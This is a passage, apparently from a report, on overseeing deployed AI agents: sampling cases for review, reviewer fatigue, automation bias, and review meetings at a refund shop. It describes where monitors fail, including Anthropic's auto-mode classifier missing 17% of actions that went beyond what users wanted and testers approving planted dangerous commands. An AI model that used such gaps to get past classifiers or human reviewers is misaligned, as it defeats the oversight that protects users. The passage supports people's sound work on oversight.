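Even well-developed rules let errors through. Programmers routinely run automatic tests on a code change before they accept it. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) counted 6,973 changes to the web framework Django that had passed such tests, and found that a separate set of verdicts rejected 1,162 of them, or one in six. False alarms also take up time. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a four-month pilot of AgentEval, a tool that warns engineers when a change has made an agent worse. Of its 23 alerts, eight were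 genuine, twelve were borderline and three were false. These counts don't include times when an agent got worse without an alert.

**Screening by another model.** A second AI model can read every trace and flag suspicious ones, including those with kinds of error nobody has written a rule for. Some of the best public figures on what such a model misses come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether to block an action before it runs. A fast filter checks each action that isn't on a list of safe ones. If the filter flags an action, the model checks it again with longer reasoning.

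On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, adding the second stage to the fast filter cut the share of harmless actions flagged from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A model that screens refunds could easily make a similar mistake and accept "I posted it on Monday" as proof, as the refund agent did.

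The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so its 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. A bigger problem is that the cases all came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed, and a classifier may well do worse on those.

A newer test avoids this problem by planting the errors. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier stopped 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), while paid human testers stopped 143. But these commands were clearly dangerous, unlike a mistaken €40 refund, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

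A shop that reviews cases afterwards can tolerate more false alarms than a tool that interrupts a programmer. Suppose 60 of a shop's 2,000 refunds are bad. If Anthropic's rates held for refunds, which nobody has tested, the two stages together would flag about 58 cases and miss ten of the bad refunds. The fast filter alone would flag about 221 and miss four. At roughly five minutes a case, catching those six extra bad refunds would take reviewers nearly fourteen more hours.

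**Random samples.** A computer draws cases from a numbered list, so every case has a known chance of selection and no one needs to guess in advance what might go wrong. Of the five methods, only this one lets the shop estimate how often the agent errs across all its cases. However, a small sample will usually contain no rare errors.

### How large a random sample has to be

Let p be the share of cases that contain an error and n the number of cases in the sample. One randomly drawn case is free of error with probability 1 − p, and all n cases are free of error with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of drawing at least one error is therefore

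1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a larger deployer's agent handles 10,000 cases a week and makes a serious error in 0.5% of them, that is fifty serious errors a week. Reviewers who read 100 random cases each week would have a 39% chance (1 − 0.995^100) of seeing at least one, so in about three weeks out of five they would see none.

To find the sample that gives a 95% chance, set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solve for n, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.995, or 598 cases after rounding up. The size of the weekly caseload hardly matters. The formula treats each draw as independent, so it gives 598 for a million cases as well as for 10,000. (Drawing without repeats from 10,000 reduces the number slightly, to about 580.)

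All this assumes that reviewers recognise every error in the cases they open. If they recognise only 60%, the rate of errors they can find drops from 0.5% to 0.3%. A sample of 100 then gives them a 26% chance of finding one, and they need 998 cases for a 95% chance.

| | Reviewers recognise every error | Reviewers recognise 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding an error in 100 cases | 39% | 26% |
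| Cases needed for a 95% chance | 598 | 998 |
| Weeks needed at 50 cases a week | 12 | 20 |

The last row shows how long this takes for a team like the refund shop's. If one refund in 200 has a serious error, two reviewers who together read fifty random cases every Tuesday will probably find one in the first few weeks. They need twelve weeks to be 95% sure of finding one, so a single Tuesday without a serious error is very weak evidence that the agent works.

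A small sample with no errors is weak evidence that an agent's error rate is low. By the rule of three, if a random sample of n cases contains no errors, the true error rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as about 3/n. The rule comes from setting (1 − p)^n, the chance of finding no errors in n cases when the error rate is p, equal to 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After fifty clean refunds, the rate could therefore be as high as 6%, or 120 bad refunds a week out of 2,000. After four clean weekly samples of fifty, the limit falls to 1.5%, provided that the agent and its work haven't changed in the meantime. If reviewers recognise only 60% of errors, the limit becomes about 5/n, so the error rate could be as high as 10% after they find no errors in fifty refunds.

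The rule doesn't work for cases that someone picked by hand. Fifty clean refunds from the top of the list may all come from Monday morning, when the warehouse log was working.

### Why alarms need a random sample beside them

Suppose the deployer with 10,000 weekly cases adds an alarm that flags 500 of them. The reviewers read all 500 and find 20 errors. They also read a random 190 of the 9,500 unflagged cases and find one more.

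The alarm caught an estimated 20 of about 70 errors. Reviewers found 20 errors in the flagged cases and one in the unflagged cases, but they read only one in fifty of the unflagged cases, so that one error represents about fifty.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 500 | 9,500 |
| Cases reviewed | 500 | 190 |
| Errors found | 20 | 1 |
| Cases that each reviewed case represents | 1 | 50 |
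| Estimated errors | 20 | 50 |

The estimated total is 70 errors, a rate of 0.7%, including 50 that the alarm missed. Counting only the flagged errors would understate the rate at 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. Dividing the 21 errors found by the 690 cases reviewed would overstate it at 3%, because the reviewers deliberately read many suspicious cases.

The estimate of 70 errors is very uncertain because 50 of them are extrapolated from one case. The estimate would have been 20 if the random sample had missed that case, and 120 if it had included one more error. An exact 95% interval for one error in 190 runs from about 0.01% to 2.9%, or from 1 to about 275 errors among the unflagged cases. The deployer therefore can't tell whether its alarm catches nearly all of the errors or fewer than a tenth of them, but it does know that the alarm misses some, which it couldn't have learned from reading flagged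 cases alone.

Reviewers would need to find about fifteen errors in unflagged cases to get the unflagged number to within roughly half of its true value. At one error per 190 cases, that means reading nearly 3,000 cases, which would take fifteen weeks at the present pace. Reviewing flagged cases is a much faster way to find errors to correct, because one in every 25 contains an error. Reviewers who cut back on flagged cases to improve the estimate would leave the cases more likely to contain errors unread, so most deployers will have to accept a rough estimate that improves over some months.

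Published comparisons can have the same gap. Anthropic also compared real sessions in which users approved the agent's actions by hand with sessions in which the classifier approved them. It reports that 6.3% of the manual sessions and 2.4% of the others involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. But it looked only at sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. If these systems detect harm more readily in one kind of session than in the other, the two percentages aren't comparable. A random sample of unflagged sessions would have helped to show whether they are.

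### What teams do in practice

The most detailed account of working practice comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or on trial and received 306 survey responses from people who build agents. Their main results use the 86 responses about agents in production or on trial.

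Only 31 people answered the survey's question about how they evaluate an agent's output. Of these, 23 (74%) relied on people, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules (respondents could choose several). The 74% covers more than routine review, since it also includes teams where an expert helped to build a test set before launch or an engineer approves each recommendation before anyone acts on it. The survey doesn't show how many teams regularly read a sample of past cases.

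Of the 60 people who answered, 68% said their agent takes at most about ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Such frequent stops keep each trace short, so reviewing one takes less work than reviewing Magentic-One's 7,230-word log.

The interviews are more informative about selection. The teams that used a model as a judge all combined it with human review. The judge gives each response a confidence score, experts receive the low-scoring responses, and the team draws a random sample of the high-scoring ones. This combines an alarm with a random sample, as in the example above. Pan and colleagues give two teams as examples, one of which prepares requests for insurance approval. That team otherwise learns about mistakes only through financial losses or delays for patients. The paper doesn't give the size of the random samples, so we can't tell what the teams could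 have detected with them.

The sample over-represents the researchers' professional networks and teams in the Americas, and Pan and colleagues advise against reading the percentages as fixed rates. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* adds that the data come from first-hand accounts, not an experiment, and that the number of answers varies by question. The teams that agreed to talk had also successfully deployed an agent, so they may be more careful than most. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of how people evaluate products built on language models, cites earlier research in which many teams had only "basic health checks" for systems whose output varies.

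Programming agents have since begun to stop less often for approval. In its August 2026 article, Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. From 14 August it made the classifier the default for new sessions on several of its plans, instead of user approval. For these users, a model now screens actions first, and anyone who wants to know what it let through has to check afterwards.

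### What a review costs

Participants in the NIST workshops repeatedly named cost as a reason for not monitoring, but the report doesn't estimate what a review costs. The AgentEval pilot compared how long engineers took to investigate a problem before and after they had the tool. However, it compared the engineers' recollections with system logs, and the two measure time from different start and end points, so the difference can't be trusted. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* has a better design, although its reviewers are AI models rather than people. It records the cost and duration of each review, the share of wrong changes accepted, and the share of correct changes rejected. A deployer could record the same four numbers for its own reviewers.

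Until it has them, the refund shop can use its estimate of about five minutes a case. At that rate, a random sample of 598 cases would take about 50 hours to review, more than a full-time week for one person, and a sample of 998 would take about 83 hours. Both are far more than the six hours the shop has on a Tuesday.

An organisation that can review 50 of its refund agent's cases a week might choose 35 at random from everything the agent handled, including refusals, ten flagged by an alarm or a screening model, and five complaints. Refunds over €200 don't need a separate category because an employee already approves them before payment. The reviewers should record results separately for each group and estimate the error rate from the random cases, including flagged cases only if they are weighted to correct for how they were selected. With 35 random cases a week, reviewers would need 18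 weeks for a 95% chance of seeing an error that affects one refund in 200. Faults in the agent's method are often far more common than wrong results. If the agent skipped the warehouse check in one case out of ten, 35 random traces would include at least one such case 97% of the time.

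## Why reviewers miss errors, and what helps them

Sampling a trace with a skipped warehouse check helps the shop only if the reviewer notices the omission. She has to spot a missing line in a record that otherwise looks normal, and she has two dozen other cases to read that morning.

### How experienced developers check their agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes how people do this kind of work. In July and August 2025, the researchers interviewed 17 software developers for about an hour each. All of them used agents at work at least weekly, 12 of them daily, and 13 had programmed for at least seven years. The researchers chose heavy users because whatever these people find difficult is probably harder for everyone else.

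They found four forms of oversight work:

- Control in advance. Developers write standing instructions and forbid certain actions. One keeps a list of things the agent may never delete, while others leave the default settings alone.
- Planning with the agent. Developer and agent draft a plan together and cut the task into pieces small enough to test separately.
- Watching the agent work. The participants rarely did this. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long, and one said that redirecting a stray agent didn't work, so she had to stop it and start again.
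- Review afterwards. Participants talked about this most, and their effort varied with the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

Developers found it hard to review the code afterwards because they hadn't written it. One who only wanted to change a font size spent quite a while working out how the program was built. Developers also had to start the review again after each correction, because an agent that fixes one fault may change other parts of the code.

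They coped by taking four shortcuts, and each has a counterpart at the refund shop.

1. They treated the agent's plan as a record of what it did. One participant read the plan and the result and said, "I don't care what it does in between." A refund agent's plan can include "check the warehouse log" whether or not the agent goes on to do so.
2. They treated passed tests as proof of correct code. One argued that with guaranteed good tests nobody would need to look at the code at all. Good tests are hard to guarantee, as the Django changes showed. If the shop tested its agent on twenty returns that had all arrived, the agent could pass without ever querying the warehouse.
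3. They skimmed. They looked over summaries and the names of functions, or asked the agent to draw a diagram of its own changes, which makes the reviewer dependent on the agent's account.
4. They trusted the agent on unfamiliar ground. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, because every line "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same task and felt safer when they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

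Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. Whether the shortcuts are acceptable depends on how many errors they let through, which interviews can't show. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, though the other five described similar experiences. Participants also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which may be why they saw little need to watch them. The division into four forms partly reflects the interview questions, which covered what people did before, during and after a run.

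### Automation bias, and its opposite

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong answer that she could have checked, or to overlook a problem because no alarm went off. Dhanorkar and colleagues see signs of it in the fourth shortcut. The EU AI Act mentions the bias by name, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences. A warning about the bias won't help much if the reviewer, like the developer who didn't know Go, has nothing to check the answer against.

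But people don't always defer to a machine. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether human overseers correct an AI system that discriminates (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to pay back. They then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out both.

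Next, 1,411 professionals from personnel departments and banks each chose between two applicants twelve times. 460 of the professionals had no AI, 474 had a fair model and 477 had a generic one. The researchers told them which kind they had, and that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had performed well.

The professionals followed the discriminatory advice as readily as the fair advice, but did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The advice still changed their choices. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair models, this preference disappeared, and with the generic models, they discriminated against women and Italians.

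Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. People can override a system constantly and still pass on its bias, because its small influence on each choice adds up. An organisation that counted the overrides in this experiment would have thought its oversight was strong.

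The experiment was artificial. The professionals chose between strangers for a few euros, using a table of six characteristics, and some later criticised the selection. The researchers also trained their models on a small data set without a separate test set. The result supports EU Policy Lab's (2025) conclusion that human oversight alone does not prevent discrimination, but it is weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in a real personnel department.

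In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. They wanted guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether decisions had turned out well. The refund shop can provide both, with a written rule on what counts as proof of return and a list of the parcels that had arrived within three weeks.

### Rare errors

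In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people who search images for a target, as baggage screeners do, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. One explanation is that people who rarely find a target stop looking sooner. Reading a trace is a different task from searching an image, so the effect may not carry over.

Reviewers may get worse at recognising errors as an agent makes fewer of them. Suppose an agent's error rate falls from 3% to 0.5%, and the share of errors that reviewers recognise falls from 80% to 60%. In every 1,000 cases, reviewers would miss six of 30 errors before the change and two of five after it. Fewer errors get through, but reviewers who believe they still catch 80% will underestimate how many remain.

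In a test closer to the review of AI agents, Anthropic had paid testers work on a coding task in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced one ordinary permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands overall. They stopped about 17% of those that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after fifty or more prompts.

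Rarity, boredom or growing trust in the agent could each explain this drop, and the experiment gives no way to tell them apart. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomised when the command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already seen fifty prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers' own code wasn't at risk either, so they probably took less care than they would have at work.

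### More work than people can read

A reviewer who would recognise an error still misses it if she has no time to open the case. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company with several hundred engineers where reviewers' lack of time became a problem. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code that colleagues can discuss and approve before somebody merges it into the main version. The researchers obtained data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

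The company reached its goal in the tenth month. By then, it labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The median length of a pull request had also risen, from 35 changed lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
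|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

As the number of changes to review grew, the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Human review fell partly because the company began letting software approve some changes late in the period. Reviewers don't seem to have been less careful with AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones were about as likely to get a human review and drew about 9% more comments.

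Data from other organisations are less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across 224 organisations, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use, a rate that held steady. The rate for pull requests with traceable AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors account for much of it. Human comments per thousand lines of code declined. In open-source projects, according to *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people make with AI close without an explicit review, although someone may have read them without leaving a record.

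At the company that doubled its output, He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed roughly level, drifting from 91% to 85%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers followed their AI-written changes with bug fixes no more often than with new features.

The merge rate is weak evidence, because reviewers who approve without reading let bad changes through as easily as good ones. Reverts are better evidence, but somebody has to notice the fault before reverting the change. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 changes are bad, and developers notice and revert 20 of them. Later, 100 of every 1,000 are bad, but developers read less and again catch only 20. The revert rate is 2% in both periods, while the number of bad changes left in the code has risen from 30 to 80 per 1,000.

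The figures make it unlikely that many changes broke something immediately, since developers would have had to undo those changes. But the figures could miss security holes, or code that works but is hard to maintain. He and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such problems. They studied a single company that was keen on AI and didn't limit spending on AI tools.

### Habit, or a better way to supervise

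According to Anthropic's August 2026 article, users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that many click through by reflex. In addition, 62% of users have at some point bypassed the permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about commands to the operating system.

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy suggests another explanation. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve every step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let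 the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

The 97% fits both readings. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a user who reads every prompt and rejects only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9%. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they don't approve everything out of habit. (They may reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, which needn't mean that they found an error.)

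The evidence for the habit reading is better, at least for single prompts, because the study with paid testers planted a known danger and counted how many people let it through. Nobody has done the same for experienced users who supervise by interrupting. They interrupt more often, but the figures don't show whether they do so at the right moments. New and experienced users may also be different kinds of people, since those who dislike the tool won't stay for 750 sessions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text as copied by The Greek Courier, notes that the product asked for manual approval by default, so part of the shift may be users adjusting the settings to their taste.

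Anthropic's emphasis also differs between the two publications. In August, it was arguing for replacing approval prompts with its own classifier, so it had a reason to stress how badly people handle those prompts.

### Skill after months of working with AI

If a screening model flags suspicious refunds, reviewers may gradually get worse at finding errors it doesn't flag. Some evidence on this comes from colonoscopies, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

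*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a drop of about 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

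Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Fortune (2025) that he was surprised by the result and suspected over-reliance on AI was part of the cause. But the study wasn't randomised, and the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused the drop.

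A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the period, 26.7% during it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the less experienced doctors' rate was no better or worse after the period with AI than before it.

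The two studies don't quite contradict each other. They counted different growths, and three of the less experienced Norwegian doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The Norwegian doctors also stopped using the AI entirely, whereas the Polish centres were using it routinely when their doctors did the later unassisted examinations. Doctors may become less watchful when they use AI on some patients and not on others, and recover once they stop using it altogether. Neither study tested this. On this evidence, an organisation shouldn't assume that its reviewers will lose their skill, but it has good reason to check.

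### What might help

Most of the evidence for the usual remedies comes from fields other than AI agents. The exception is planting errors, which Anthropic has tried with an agent's permission prompts, but only to measure how often people miss them.

At the refund shop, the reviewer could decide for herself before she sees the agent's answer, as Herrmann suggests. In a 2021 experiment on AI advice, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that design features that make people think first, such as asking for their own answer before showing the AI's, reduced over-reliance. Participants disliked the features that worked best, so busy staff may well drop them. The experiment tested single recommendations, not an agent's chain of actions.

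This remedy suits refunds because the reviewer can reach her own decision in a few minutes. For a long programming task, she would have to do most of the agent's work herself. Even for refunds, she still has to open the trace afterwards, because if the parcel did arrive, she and the agent will agree whether or not the agent checked. Her own decision can also be biased, as the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment discriminated even without help from AI.

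In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how accountability affected people who used an automated aid. Those who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of automation bias. These participants had to answer for results, which are hard to use in a weekly review of an agent. If one case in 200 contains a serious error, a reviewer who reads 25 cases a week meets one about every eight weeks, which is far too rarely to judge her performance. The shop can more easily check whether she opened the trace and looked up the parcel, but nobody has shown that holding her to those steps has the same effect.

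Planting known errors among the items under review can make the review's results usable again. In airport security, software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of ordinary bags and then tells the screener whether she caught them. This shows how many weapons screeners miss, gives them feedback, and exposes them to weapons more often.

The shop could slip five altered cases into the fifty that its reviewers read each week. If 3% of the real cases contain errors, about one in eight of all the cases read would then contain one. After eight weeks, the reviewers would have read forty planted errors. If they caught 24, their recognition rate would be 60%, with a 95% interval from about 43% to 75%. The sample-size calculation in the previous section used an assumed value for this rate. Reviewers would spend 25 minutes a week on altered cases instead of real ones.

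The planted cases should exist only in the review queue, so that nobody pays out a fictitious refund. Anthropic similarly changed only the text that the testers saw, so no dangerous command could run. The shop also has to leave planted errors out of its estimate of the agent's error rate. If all the planted errors involve a missing warehouse query, reviewers will learn to look for little else. Staff may invent errors that are easier to spot than real ones, in which case the 60% is too high. Telling reviewers that planted cases exist, but not which ones they are, seems fairer than keeping the practice secret. It may also make them more attentive, but it is not yet known whether planting errors improves the review of agents.

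The case for workload caps and rotation is indirect. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of reviews with comments stayed at about three a month per reviewer, and reviewers approved everything beyond that without comment, as if they had a fixed amount of attention. He and colleagues recommend, but did not test, setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, and keeping track of the code that people no longer read. A cap works only if the organisation accepts that the remaining cases go unread and records them as unread, as the refund shop does under its rule for absences.

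The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test is a reason to try shorter sessions, such as two blocks of twelve or thirteen cases with other work in between. People rotated in from other departments bring a fresh view, like the warehouse worker who looked up parcels out of curiosity. But new reviewers know the policy less well and may have to trust the agent where an experienced colleague would object. They may also pick up the team's shortcuts along with its procedure.

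A deployer can also ask people to make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject plans thirteen times as often as single prompts, which suggests that they think harder about plans. The shop could have an employee approve the agent's procedure for a new kind of return instead of every refund above €200. But an approved plan doesn't show what the agent actually did, and reviewers who assume it does are taking the first of the developers' shortcuts. Someone would still have to compare a sample of traces with the plan.

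## Regular review meetings and the changes they lead to

After the refund shop's two reviewers have read their cases and made notes, the agent still works as it did last week. A new employee might learn from a colleague's remark that a customer saying "I posted it on Monday" isn't proof, but the agent will keep accepting it until somebody changes its instructions, tools or permissions.

One reviewer's note seldom justifies a change, because a single unchecked refund could be a one-off mistake. If the other reviewer has found two more, and a customer has complained about something similar, the shop probably has a fault to repair, but the reviewers have to compare notes to find this out.

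### One meeting, from the cases to the check

The reviewers, Novak and Simmons, write up their findings and meet Brandt, the owner, at 11.30. The technician who maintains the payment tool joins them. They have half an hour and a list with one line per finding, giving the case number, how the case got into the sample, what the agent did and which rule applies. They begin with any changes due that week, since a group that runs out of time drops whatever comes last, but today nothing is due.

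In three of the thirty random cases, the agent paid without a warehouse entry. That is 10%, although with so few cases the true share could be from about 2% to 27%. Simmons compares the three traces and notices that all of them date from Saturday afternoon, when the warehouse log was down. Each time, the agent queried the log, received an error message and then accepted what the customer said. An instruction to "always query the warehouse log" would have changed nothing, because the agent had already queried it in all three cases.

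The meeting reviews the overrides next. Employees reversed eleven of the agent's decisions last week. Eight of these were refusals of gift returns in which the name on the parcel differed from the name on the order. Two of the five complaints in the sample have the same cause, but nobody had connected them with the overrides because the helpline had filed them under "slow service".

Novak and Simmons also both read the same five cases without seeing each other's verdicts, so together they review 45 different cases instead of 50. They disagree on one, in which the warehouse had logged a parcel containing a single shoe. Simmons would have paid because the policy requires only a log entry, but Novak would have refused. Brandt decides that the agent should pass incomplete returns to an employee, since a vote would settle this case without fixing the gap in the agent's instructions.

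The group considers two repairs for the Saturday fault and decides to make both. A new line in the agent's instructions takes ten minutes to write, but the agent may misread it. A block in the payment tool works whatever the agent does, but the technician will need until Friday to build it, and it will hold up every refund during an outage.

| Finding | Change | Owner | Deadline | Check next Tuesday |
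|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays when the log is down | New instruction today; then a block on refunds without a warehouse entry | Technician | Friday | Search all refunds since Friday for any without an entry |
| Agent refuses gift returns | Agent matches parcels by order number | Brandt | Thursday | Count overrides for this reason; read five gift refunds |
| Policy is silent on incomplete returns | Agent passes them to an employee | Brandt | Today | Both reviewers judge the same three incomplete returns |

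*Reviewing the Team's Performance*, a debriefing guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, has the team leader finish by summarising the lessons and setting goals. The shop needs something more specific than a goal, because nobody could tell from "handle outages better" what they should do by Friday.

The following Tuesday, the technician reports that the block is in place. Novak checks every refund paid since Friday and finds that each has a log entry. But the log hasn't failed again, so nobody knows what happens to the waiting refunds during an outage. The item stays open. Overrides for gift returns have fallen from eight to one. This could mean that employees have given up correcting the agent, or that it now pays anyone who mentions a gift, so the check includes reading some gift refunds. If an owner misses a deadline twice, the item goes to the managing director.

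### False warnings in a car plant

Herrmann describes two manufacturers that had to turn everyday experience with a system into changes to it. Both used predictive maintenance.

The first was the chassis division of a German car manufacturer, with about 1,500 employees. Its project team wrote down hypotheses about which fluctuations in the sensor data pointed to a coming fault, and turned these hypotheses into thresholds. When a reading crossed a threshold, the software sent a warning to the plant operator, who decided whether the warning mattered. At first the hypotheses came from the staff's observations, but the team soon saw that machine learning could take over the work of forming them.

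In the test phase, the software produced many false warnings. Each one meant an operator had to cross the plant to inspect a machine, so operators coped by collecting warnings and picking out the urgent ones. The false warnings also put operators' trust in the system at risk. After an unfounded warning, or a breakdown without any warning, staff had to consider whether to change the hypotheses and thresholds, and operators and technical specialists often did this together. Operators also had to document how they handled each warning, both to help with later ones and to provide material for a machine-learning system.

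Involving several people makes sense because a threshold that produces fewer false warnings usually misses more faults. Suppose a vibration limit produces 40 warnings a month, of which 4 are genuine, and a higher limit would produce 15, of which 3 are genuine. An operator can say what 25 fewer inspections are worth, but a planner is needed to say what the one missed breakdown would cost in lost production.

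The evidence on this plant comes from company documents and four interviews, with an operator, a master craftsman, a systems specialist and a planner. Herrmann used it to identify 77 challenges in introducing the system. He doesn't report whether the joint revisions made false warnings less frequent.

### Weekly meetings at a pump maker

The second company makes pumps, installs them at customers' sites and monitors them through sensors. Its monitoring tool displays live data and statistics, and sends a warning when a reading crosses a fixed threshold. It also uses machine learning to flag unusual patterns that no rule covers.

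The customer service team includes electricians and mechatronic engineers, who know the pumps, and data analysts, who know the tool. It starts an investigation when a customer reports a problem, when an analyst sees a worrying trend, or when either kind of automatic detection finds something. When the tool flags an unusual pattern, the analysts explain which data led to the flag. The electricians and engineers then judge whether the pattern indicates a serious fault or something rare but harmless.

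If the team understands the cause, it protects the customer's pump from the fault and adds a new rule to the threshold software. If the same pattern recurs, the tool can show the technician which rule the pattern triggered. Herrmann concedes that turning the AI's findings into rules may look like unproductive extra work, but says it makes the staff feel in control. It also leaves a written record of what the team has learned.

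The data analysts connect the service team with the developers of the monitoring tool, and weekly meetings help to refine the tool. Without this contact, a technician who knows that a warning is useless might not know which part of the model to complain about, and the developer might not hear about the problem. Other departments learned from the service team less easily, through formal reports, and Herrmann would like the team's insights to reach the people who design and build the pumps more freely.

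The refund shop has no data analysts. If it bought its agent from an outside company, it may not have a weekly meeting with the developers either. Brandt can change the instructions herself, but she has to report a fault in the model to the supplier and wait. She can describe the fault much better with the traces and the list of findings than by saying only that the agent sometimes forgets the warehouse.

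### Who may change the system

At the car plant, middle managers expected many warnings to be inaccurate or uneconomic. They proposed that only a few "key users" should be able to change the system and assign the resulting maintenance work, because they feared that operators might otherwise manipulate the warning thresholds to give themselves less to do.

Central control lets managers see who changed what. But interviewees worried that key users would have too much work and know too little about the individual machines, and that they might base their decisions more on mistrust than on expertise.

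Operators preferred the opposite arrangement, in which the people who work with a machine can change its warnings at once, at least as an experiment. A team of experienced operators, foremen and specialist workshops then decides whether to keep the change. The team can check whether the new setting would have worked better in past cases. This arrangement makes more use of what the staff know, but decisions may become informal and hard to trace, and managers may feel they are losing control.

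These are two of Herrmann's ten patterns for organising work with AI. He prefers the operators' version because it keeps experienced people in charge, but he says that no single choice suits every company. The patterns come from the literature and from options discussed in the two companies, and he acknowledges that they lack empirical support. In an earlier paper, *Keeping the Organization in the Loop as a General Concept*, Herrmann and Pfeiffer (2023) compared their framework with the literature on AI in radiology. They found many overlaps but had to add supervision and quality assurance.

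The shop could combine the two arrangements by letting any reviewer make the agent stricter straight away, for example by sending all gift returns to an employee until Tuesday. Only Brandt could make it more lenient, and only after the group has looked at past cases. An agent that is too strict delays some refunds by a few days, but if it is too lenient, the shop may never recover the money it pays out. Whoever makes a change enters it in the list, so that the group knows at the next meeting why the agent's behaviour changed.

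Herrmann also distinguishes four levels of effort in quality management. At the lowest, a company tests its AI when introducing it and then regards it as reliable. At the second, individual users check the output regularly. At the third, a team shares the task of quality assurance, and at the highest, it is a continuous part of all relevant business processes. The refund shop is at the third level. Herrmann doesn't estimate how many hours each level takes, but the shop's half-hour meeting of four people takes two working hours a week, on top of the reading.

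### The same override again and again

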